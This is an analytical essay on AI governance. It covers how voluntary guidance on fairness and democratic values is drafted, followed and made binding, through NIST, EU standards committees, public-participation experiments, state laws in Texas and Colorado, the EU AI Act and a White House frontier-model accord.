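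The same could happen with a tool that ranks job applicants. Its vendor might publish a page on fairness that names an officer and lists principles, and earn full marks even though the tool's selection-rate ratio is 0.4. A competitor with a ratio of 0.9 and no such page would score zero. To compare the vendors' conduct, someone would have to send both tools the same applications, as Gao and colleagues did with language models, or read the vendors' internal test results. Outside researchers can rarely do either without the vendor's help.

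Disclosure still has some value of its own because notice and explanation are democratic values. A company that tells applicants nothing about its software has failed on both, whatever its ratio. For values such as equal treatment, disclosure only gives outsiders a starting point for checking whether the company upholds them.

### What would have happened anyway?

None of these studies can show what agencies or companies would have done without the guidance. Lage and colleagues looked at work before and after the Blueprint, but every department received it on the same day, so there was no department without it to compare. The studies of the White House commitments and the election accord covered only companies that had signed, and Obar and colleagues scored each company only once.

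An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose the share of companies that publish bias tests changed as follows.

| | Before the commitments | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Similar companies that did not sign | 20% | 45% | +25 points |

The share of signatories publishing test results doubled from 30% to 60%, but it rose by about 25 points among the other companies too, perhaps because customers had begun to ask for the results. The commitments could therefore explain only about five of the signatories' 30 points. A researcher who looked only at the signatories might credit the commitments with the whole increase. A study that scored only the signatories, and only afterwards, would report 60% and could not measure the change in either group.

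Even this comparison could overstate the commitments' effect, because companies choose whether to sign, and those already planning to publish more have less to lose by signing. It could also understate the effect if companies that did not sign copied those that did, since that would raise the figures in both rows of the table and shrink the difference between them.

Nobody measured the companies in early 2023, so neither critics nor supporters have a baseline for comparison. Even an average as low as 52% would be an achievement if the same companies would otherwise have scored 30%.

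A government could plan in advance to measure whether companies follow its voluntary guidance. It could score companies before asking them for commitments, and score similar companies that it did not ask. Among its own suppliers, it could choose at random which ones to ask first to publish their bias tests. If it then tested the products of both groups, it would learn whether the request had changed the software as well as the documentation.

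## Who decides which values go into the documents?

An organisation that faithfully follows a guidance document puts into practice the values its writers chose. Those writers can praise participation and openness and still work in private. Wong notes that procedural values such as participation and transparency help people see a process as legitimate. To judge how democratic the drafting was, a reader needs to know who took part, who could refuse a change and what the public could see.

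| Text | Who took part | Who could refuse a change | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Blueprint | Federal agencies, and people and groups the science office heard from | The White House | Lists of those it heard from, but no draft |
| NIST's AI RMF | Anyone who sent comments or joined a workshop | NIST | Two drafts, and the comments on them |
| European AI standard | Experts appointed by national standards bodies | National bodies, by vote, and the European Commission at the end | The draft, once it reaches public enquiry |

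### Listening sessions and open comment

The White House science office heard from hundreds of people before it published the Blueprint, but its formal request for comments was about biometrics. The office never released a draft of the five principles, so outsiders could raise concerns but not object to specific wording. This lends some support to the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about consultation, although the Chamber had taken part.

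NIST was more open to outsiders. It asked for ideas in July 2021, published a concept paper that December, and released drafts in March and August 2022. It received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations and put them online. Readers can compare the drafts to see what changed. NIST set fairness, accountability and transparency apart as "guiding principles" in the first draft, then listed them in the second among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with safety and security.

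But commenters had no vote, and an organisation with paid policy staff can respond to a long draft more easily than a job applicant can. Open comment also did not protect the finished text. In 2025 the White House, without first asking the public, told NIST which subjects to remove.

### How a committee writes a European standard

In 2023 the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the EU's AI Act. A company that follows the finished standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, so the writers' choices matter more than they would in most voluntary texts.

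The work takes place in a joint committee called JTC 21. Experts draft each standard in working groups, mostly by consensus. Meanwhile, according to the European Commission, each country's standards body brings companies, researchers and campaigners together in a "mirror committee" to agree on a single national position. The draft then goes to public enquiry. Anyone in a member country may then comment, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. National bodies normally vote on the final text. The Commission can still decline to recognise it, and member governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards.

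The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses, but they have no vote. According to slides from CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2024), they can join the working groups as experts but are only observers in the technical committee.

Most other participants, or their employers, pay a membership fee to a national body and usually cover travel and hotels. A multinational can join the national bodies of several countries where it has offices. In *Bias baked in* (2025), an unnamed expert tells the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, and then realising that "they all have the same line manager". By comparison, the trade union confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, of which AI is only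 a part.

### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%), and 13 from civil society (9%).

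The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry was in the majority, but called this a "functional feature" of highly technical work and noted that civil society was better represented than in other product safety fields. A year later, however, the Commission cited a questionnaire by the committee's own inclusiveness group, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

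The two counts may differ mainly over consultants. If the survey classed all 24 consultants as independents, company employees would be only 54 of the 143 people on the campaigners' list, or 38%. Consultants do not have to say publicly who pays them, so it is hard to know how many are independent. The campaigners also relied on what people said about themselves online, and their list leaves out some of JTC 21's more than 200 experts. The survey results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many experts responded.

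Numbers are only a rough guide to influence. The small business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management, a powerful position. But an officer on one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

According to an expert quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, large technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for which Workday has a certificate, as the European standard for quality management. Risk in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, while in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, an employer could have weighed applicants' rights against its own profits. The European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable and the committee is writing a different one, so the Commission's power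 to refuse mattered more in this case than the number of committee seats any group held.

### Secrecy and haste

The committee's minutes are not public either. The European Commission argues that a draft standard has no legal effect, so the public has no overriding interest in seeing the documents behind it, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. It also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that build AI. That objection is reasonable, since a standard written without those companies might be unworkable. The argument about legal effect is weaker, because by the time a standard on bias has legal effect, the committee has already chosen how to measure bias.

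The campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave. The ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026) found no maladministration. The ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, concluded that the Commission properly reviews the standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

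The standards are also late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC cut some steps. They asked for a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for final comments. If the result of the public enquiry is positive, there will be no final vote, and the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the standard's next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A consumer group could therefore report a serious flaw during the enquiry and the standard could still be published without a fix.

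MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that leaders of several of the standards asked to bring back the consensus process. According to ETUC, the committee's chair then prepared a plan to take experts' concerns into account.

### Do companies consult the people they affect?

Many official texts recommend that companies involve the public when they build AI. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared this advice with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the White House science office and the OECD, to find out what participation is supposed to achieve. The two most common aims, each found in the guidance of 26 organisations, were to shift some decision-making power to the people affected and to understand the setting in which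 a system will work. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Most answered about a particular system, so they described their experience rather than their ideals.

| Group | Said their system affects it | Involved it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

Companies involved non-users in at most about a third of the systems known to affect them (11 out of 32), and involved the public in at most a seventh of the systems known to affect the public. Statistically, companies were no more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it. For a tool that ranks job applicants, this would mean consulting the recruiters who use it but not the applicants.

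Practitioners mostly consulted people to learn what customers needed. Only 11% said they wanted to give the people affected some say. They usually relied on prototype and usability tests, which come after someone has decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had decided a system's purpose with the people it would affect. One had warned managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that the managers cared mainly about bad publicity.

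Kallina and colleagues recruited volunteers for a study on stakeholder involvement, so their sample probably overrepresents people who care about it, and practice elsewhere may be worse. The sample was also mostly male and British, and ten interviews are too few to support percentages. But the survey shows the main gap clearly enough, which is that the guidance is meant to share power while companies mostly do customer research.

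### A chatbot constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, asked the public directly. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). A survey company recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial had produced many off-topic answers. The screening made the answers more useful but the sample less representative.

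Participants used Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups. They saw short proposed rules for a chatbot, voted to agree, disagree or pass, and could add rules of their own. The researchers supplied a few rules to start with. Participants added 1,127 and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, hateful or irrelevant statements, and some they considered technically impossible.

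They chose among the remaining statements by a score from Polis rather than by overall popularity. Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. To score a statement, it multiplies the share who agree in one group by the share who agree in the other, with a small adjustment for statements that have few votes.

| | Group A (800 people) agrees | Group B (200 people) agrees | Everyone agrees | Score |
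|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 95% | 40% | 84% | 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 |
| Rule 2 | 70% | 65% | 69% | 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455 |

Rule 1 would win a majority vote, but Polis ranks rule 2 higher because both groups support it. This protects a minority from being outvoted, as long as its members vote alike and are numerous enough for the software to detect them. Polis would probably place a few dozen people with a rare disability in a larger group, where they could still be outvoted.

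The researchers merged similar rules and reworded them for training. One rule was to choose the answer that gives the most balanced and objective information. Roughly half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

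Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. Its method resembles training on human ratings, except that a model picks the answer that better fits a written principle.

The two chatbots did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. Their political leanings were similar. The chatbot trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social characteristics in a standard test, with the largest improvements for disability and physical appearance. On contentious subjects, it more often reframed the request positively where the other refused.

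The experiment showed that a working model can incorporate public input without becoming less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public writes better rules, because the researchers compared only two constitutions, on one fixed set of tests. Anthropic still decided whom to ask and which proposals to remove, and it could discard the result. It later used this public input to add a principle on disability to the constitution for its commercial Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec, and it too chose which suggestions to accept.

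### Himmelreich's case against participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that, for the most part, such decisions should not involve more people. He raises five objections to writers who want broader and deeper public participation in the design and use of AI.

The first objection is that the usual reason for requiring a democratic say doesn't apply to much AI. A government needs its citizens' authorisation because it can force them to obey, and much AI has no such power. The second is that participation is redundant, since legislatures, regulators and courts already govern much of what AI does. The third is that it is expensive, and the burden of time and effort may fall unfairly on people who have little of either to spare. The fourth is that participants may overlook important moral problems or agree on something unjust. The last is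 that participation is the wrong response to injustice. If a hiring tool discriminates against older applicants, they need the discrimination to stop and perhaps compensation, rather than a say in the tool's design.

Himmelreich would make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic, rather than involve more people in more decisions or leave everything to companies.

The objection about legitimacy has a good answer. Merel Noorman and Tsjalling Swierstra point out in *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* (2023) that AI increasingly helps make decisions that bind everyone, such as how an electricity network distributes power. People cannot easily opt out of these decisions. Private software can be almost as hard to avoid if most employers in an industry use the same ranking tool.

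Whether participation is redundant depends on how well existing institutions work. European legislators passed the AI Act but left many hard questions about bias to the committee JTC 21, where groups representing workers and consumers cannot vote. Himmelreich could reasonably reply that the committee should be improved. Publishing its minutes and requiring consultants to name their clients would probably make it more accountable than a public survey would.

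Sampling can reduce the time and effort that public participation requires. The participants in Anthropic's experiment each cast a few dozen votes, which is a small burden, especially if organisers pay people for their time. *Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, adds that democratic governance does not require everybody to take part in every decision. Participants could still agree on something unjust, but so could a legislature, and the usual safeguard is to let courts enforce rights that a majority cannot remove.

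Himmelreich's objections are therefore strongest against involving the public in each design choice, and less convincing against asking a paid random sample of the public a few general questions, such as whether every rejected applicant should be able to reach a person. Consulting a sample cannot replace a remedy for discrimination, but it could help decide what the rules should require.

### What governments have tried

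Taiwan has come closest to that model. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected a representative group of 447 volunteers. They discussed online fraud, including advertisements with faked celebrities, in small video meetings. That July the legislature passed a law that gave advertising platforms new duties. Officials already wanted to act against fraud, so the meetings may not have caused the law, but they gave legislators an idea of what informed citizens would accept.

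Governments in North America have since relied mainly on open calls, in which people choose whether to respond. Canada held a 30-day "sprint" on its national AI strategy in October 2025 and received more than 11,000 responses, which officials sorted with the help of language models. It also appointed a task force of experts. Civil society groups objected that the process was rushed and started their own consultation in 2026. In the United States, the White House received more than 10,000 comments before it wrote the 2025 Action Plan. It published the comments but did not explain how it had weighed them. The large number of responses does not make them representative, because people with strong opinions or paid time to respond are most likely to write.

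The EU's AI Act provides for a permanent advisory forum with members from industry, universities and civil society. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, academics and campaigners criticised how slowly and opaquely the Commission was setting up the forum.

NIST is trying to let more people contribute to technical standards earlier. In 2025 it began a pilot whose first topics included testing AI systems and documenting models and data. NIST staff collect ideas from anyone, write a "zero draft", revise it after public comment, and offer it to a private standards body as a starting point. A consumer group that can't afford years of committee meetings can influence the first version this way, but the standards body's committee members can still rewrite it.

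## How does voluntary guidance become binding?

Companies are free to ignore NIST guidance, even if a consumer group has helped to improve the draft. A legislature, regulator, court or customer can change that by attaching legal consequences to the guidance, without editing its text.

| Route | What it means for a company | Who enforces it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | A defence if the state sues | Usually a state attorney general | In force in Texas, repealed in Colorado |
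| Presumption of conformity | An easier way to show that a product is legal | National regulators in the EU | Waiting for the standards |
| Standard of care | Evidence for or against it in a lawsuit | The injured person | Apparently no ruling on an AI standard |
| Contract term | A condition of getting paid | The buyer | In use by federal agencies |

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A *safe harbour* is a legal rule that protects an organisation from liability if it followed a named standard. Ohio has had one for cybersecurity since 2018. It gives companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they followed a recognised security framework, such as NIST's.

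The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. Among other things, it forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. A company has a defence if it discovered its own violation through feedback, testing, state agencies' guidelines or an internal review. Internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI companion to the AI RMF, or with another recognised framework.

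The standard therefore matters less than the term "safe harbour" suggests, since a company that finds the violation by testing needs no framework. The defence also hardly matters for discrimination, because an employer would need it only if someone there had meant to discriminate. Under the Act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent, so the attorney general could not win just by showing that a hiring tool has a selection-rate ratio of 0.4.

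The reference to the "latest version" also gives the federal government some influence over Texas law. If NIST rewrites the companion, companies in Texas will have to do something different to qualify for the defence, even though no Texas legislator has voted on the change.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given companies a stronger reason to follow a standard. It required them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, whether or not it was intended. A company accused of breaking the law would have had a defence if it had found and fixed the violation and otherwise followed the AI RMF or an equivalent framework.

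The Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to start (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). Following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 is "no longer a codified legal defense" in Colorado, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor. The replacement also removed the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) by the law firm DLA Piper.

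The new law keeps several procedural values, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when software will materially influence a decision about, for example, a job, a loan or insurance. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and the software's part in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training and the authority to overrule the decision, and must not simply defer to the software.

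These duties closely resemble the Blueprint's principles on notice and human consideration, so Colorado dropped the named standards but made some of the values compulsory. "Commercially reasonable" is about as vague as "where appropriate", but the attorney general can issue rules to clarify Colorado's law, and a court may eventually have to interpret it.

The law also addresses who is responsible for a hiring tool, which Workday and the plaintiffs dispute in *Mobley*. When someone sues under Colorado's discrimination laws over an automated decision, the court divides liability between developer and user according to fault. Contract terms that shift this liability to the other party are void. An employer in Colorado therefore could not make the vendor pay for discrimination claims, although the AI RMF would allow this response to the risk.

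The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that rejected applicants cannot sue under the new law itself and that the law exempts many industries likely to use such software. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups, by contrast, asked the attorney general to revisit the draft rules because of possible conflicts with existing law and the short time to prepare.

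The law may have little effect even in January. xAI sued over the 2024 Act, and a federal court ordered the attorney general not to pursue violations of that Act or its replacement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block enforcement. The order also protects companies from later action over violations during that period. Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

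### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

The EU gives standards more legal weight. The AI Act classes hiring software as "high-risk", so its provider must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. These requirements are general. For instance, providers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take "appropriate" measures against them.

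*Harmonised standards*, such as those CEN and CENELEC are writing, supply the detail. Once the European Commission has checked a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system built to that standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider may ignore the standard, but must then show in another way that its system complies. Most will probably prefer the standard, because following a published method is cheaper than inventing and defending one.

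The presumption is rebuttable, so a regulator can still prove that a system falls short. It also applies only to the AI Act, so a rejected applicant can sue under European equality law whatever standard the provider followed. But the provider of hiring software assesses its own system without an outside body, and may be the only one to check whether it followed the standard until a regulator investigates.

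The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, reached public enquiry only that October. At that point, CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the set available by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have cited any of the standards in the Official Journal, and until it does, following them gives companies no presumption of conformity. The high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026, when companies would have had to comply without the standards, so the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to postpone the requirements for uses such as hiring until December 2027.

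The EU developed this system for products such as toys and lifts, where engineers can usually agree on what is safe. The main objection, which Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), is that with AI, standards bodies would end up making value judgments about fundamental rights, for which they have neither the expertise nor a democratic mandate.

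If the committee writing a standard on bias sets a threshold, such as a minimum selection-rate ratio, a private body has decided how much inequality the law tolerates. If the standard only tells providers to choose a measure and document the result, a provider could set itself a lax limit, meet it and have its product presumed legal. The AI RMF has the same weakness, but following it does not create a presumption that a product is legal.

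Defenders of standards can answer that somebody has to turn "appropriate" into a test, and that without a standard each company would write its own. Courts also have some control over standards. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so it can interpret them. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest in reading them can outweigh the standards bodies' copyright. But judges may take years to rule on a disputed clause, and products will be on sale in the meantime.

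A committee is well placed to specify how to sample applicants and calculate a miss rate, but elected legislators, or officials who answer to them, should decide which measure matters and how large a gap is acceptable. The AI Act leaves some room for this division of work. If standards are missing or do not adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission can adopt *common specifications*, which are official rules that carry the same presumption.

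### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant did not take reasonable care. Few statutes define reasonable care for a new technology, so lawyers turn to published standards. An American jury may treat a company's failure to follow a standard as evidence of carelessness, and compliance as evidence of care, but neither is conclusive.

The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1932. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court, in an opinion by Judge Learned Hand, held that the tugs were unseaworthy because a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. A company that follows a weak AI standard along with all its competitors could lose in court for the same reason.

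In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a hospital could test sepsis software on its own patients for $30,000. If it does not, there is a 4% chance that the software will miss a case and cause $2 million of harm, which the test would have prevented. The expected loss is 0.04 × $2 million, or $80,000, so a careful hospital would run the test. A published standard can help the injured patient on both sides of the formula. It lowers *B* by providing a ready-made method, and it makes it harder for the hospital to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

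This route works better for safety than for most democratic values. Courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, such as a missed job, and discrimination statutes have their own tests. The age claim in *Mobley*, for example, does not depend on whether Workday followed the AI RMF.

It can also discourage honest records. An employer that follows the AI RMF might record that its tool has a ratio of 0.4 and that managers accepted the risk. Plaintiffs' lawyers can usually demand that file, while a less careful competitor has no file to hand over. A safe harbour for companies that test their tools and fix the faults they find would reduce this problem.

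No American court appears to have decided whether following the AI RMF shows reasonable care, or whether ignoring it shows a lack of care. The closest recent cases concern what a company tells the public. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, which share the same lawyers and long identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI broke laws against unfair and deceptive practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

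Those allegations are unproven, but the legal theory could apply to voluntary standards too. A vendor that falsely advertises that it follows the AI RMF may have deceived its customers, even though it never had to follow the framework. But a vendor can avoid this risk by promising less.

### Contract terms

A buyer can make a standard binding by writing it into a contract, as OMB's memo M-26-04 tells agencies to do with the Unbiased AI Principles. A supplier that fails to comply may lose the contract.

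Lying about compliance is riskier still. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Cybersecurity provides a precedent. The Defense Department's contracts require many suppliers to follow NIST's security guidelines, and in October 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in defence and NASA contracts.

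The cybersecurity guidelines are much more specific than the AI RMF. An investigator can check whether a university encrypted certain files, but it is hard to prove that a supplier lied about following a framework that lets it choose its own tasks and limits. Contracts are also a poor remedy for the people affected. If a supplier breaks its promise to test for bias, the agency can withhold payment, but a rejected applicant normally cannot enforce a contract between two other parties.

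### Federal action against state AI laws

State legislatures can make voluntary guidance binding, and the Trump administration is trying to limit what they do. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a process for identifying state AI laws that the administration might challenge and linked that process to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge such laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). In November the department announced a separate task force to coordinate its own civil and criminal cases involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

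An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Either Congress has to override the law, which lawyers call *pre-emption*, or a court has to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggests that the administration may now be trying to limit state AI regulation through litigation, having failed to do so through Congress.

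In its March 2026 National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the administration asks Congress for a national standard that would override some state AI laws. According to the Wilson Center, states would keep specified powers over matters such as child protection, zoning, procurement and public services. A state might therefore lose the power to make all employers test their hiring software but still be able to require tests of software it buys for its own agencies.

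xAI sued over Colorado's AI law on 9 April 2026, arguing among other things that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. Two weeks later the federal government moved to join the case, apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Colorado's legislators then repealed the law before any court had ruled on it. The lawsuit was only one source of pressure on them, because the governor had wanted changes since he signed the Act in 2024.

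The Justice Department argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact by race or sex, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The administration also says that such laws make models less truthful. "AI models should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI," David Sacks wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The administration also argues that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and that America needs to remove such barriers to win the AI race.

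The equal protection argument is strong against an employer that repairs a hiring tool by setting a lower cut-off score for one group, because this treats individuals differently because of their race or sex. It is weak against an employer that deletes a proxy, such as the year of graduation, since the same rule still applies to everybody. The Colorado Act did not specify which repair companies should choose. Federal law has also recognised disparate impact in employment since 1971, and the Supreme Court has never struck that rule down, although Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009 that its conflict with equal protection would one day have to be resolved.

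Sacks's argument about truth applies better to a chatbot than to a ranking tool. A chatbot that changes a historical fact to please somebody is wrong. But when a ranking tool puts an applicant 51st out of 2,000, it is making a prediction, and if the tool learned from managers who underrated women, correcting it could make the prediction more accurate.

Civil rights groups worry most about the gap that pre-emption would leave. The federal government is giving up disparate impact enforcement, so state law may be the only practical protection against a tool that discriminates by accident. *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026) reports that advocates made this warning about federal policy in August. They also reject the idea that rights hold back the industry. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights organisations, calls rights "a catalyst for growth"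 in *Our Tech, Our Future*, a collection of essays by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues.

That slogan is overstated, because companies would need little persuasion if respecting civil rights always paid. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, makes a more careful case in the same collection. She argues that workers can tell employers which tools would help, and that employers should test a tool on their own data before relying on it and monitor it afterwards. This could save an employer from buying software that does not work, but the benefit to rejected applicants would still depend on what the employer did with the results.

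So far the federal campaign has not stopped the states. They were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president's warning, according to CT Mirror's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). Since October, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in formal layoff notices whether AI played a part, Mills reports. A federal proposal in July still named Colorado's 2024 Act, two months after its repeal, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

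### The White House Accord

The administration prefers voluntary commitments for the most advanced models. When the White House released its Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the accord. Each company promises four layers of control: monitoring its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, having an internal team check that the controls work, bringing in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appointing an independent board committee to oversee all this. The signatories add that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

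The accord had no deadlines at first, but the White House announced some on 3 December after a meeting with the six companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

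The deadlines make the promises easier to check, since by January reporters can ask each company for its auditor's name, but they do not make the promises legally binding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. The companies set the "minimum internal standards" themselves, so a strict auditor could still be checking a lax standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

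A company could still face legal consequences for breaking a promise. If it told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, a state could sue it for deception, much as the eight states have sued OpenAI. A company that admitted it had missed the deadline would face much less legal risk.

The requests in the quoted text are for controls "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and for models that do not hack into technical systems. The text does not mention civil rights, discrimination or privacy. The word "like" leaves the list open, and a company could choose to treat discrimination as a failure of alignment, but the text contains no request to do so. The 2023 commitments to the Biden White House were broader. They covered bias, discrimination and privacy, though only in general terms, and the White House presented them as protecting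 "Americans' rights and safety".

There are good reasons for a short agreement on frontier models to concentrate on weapons and hacking, where one failure could harm a great many people. But the auditor assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", so a company could pass the audit without anyone having tested whether its model treats Black and White job applicants alike.
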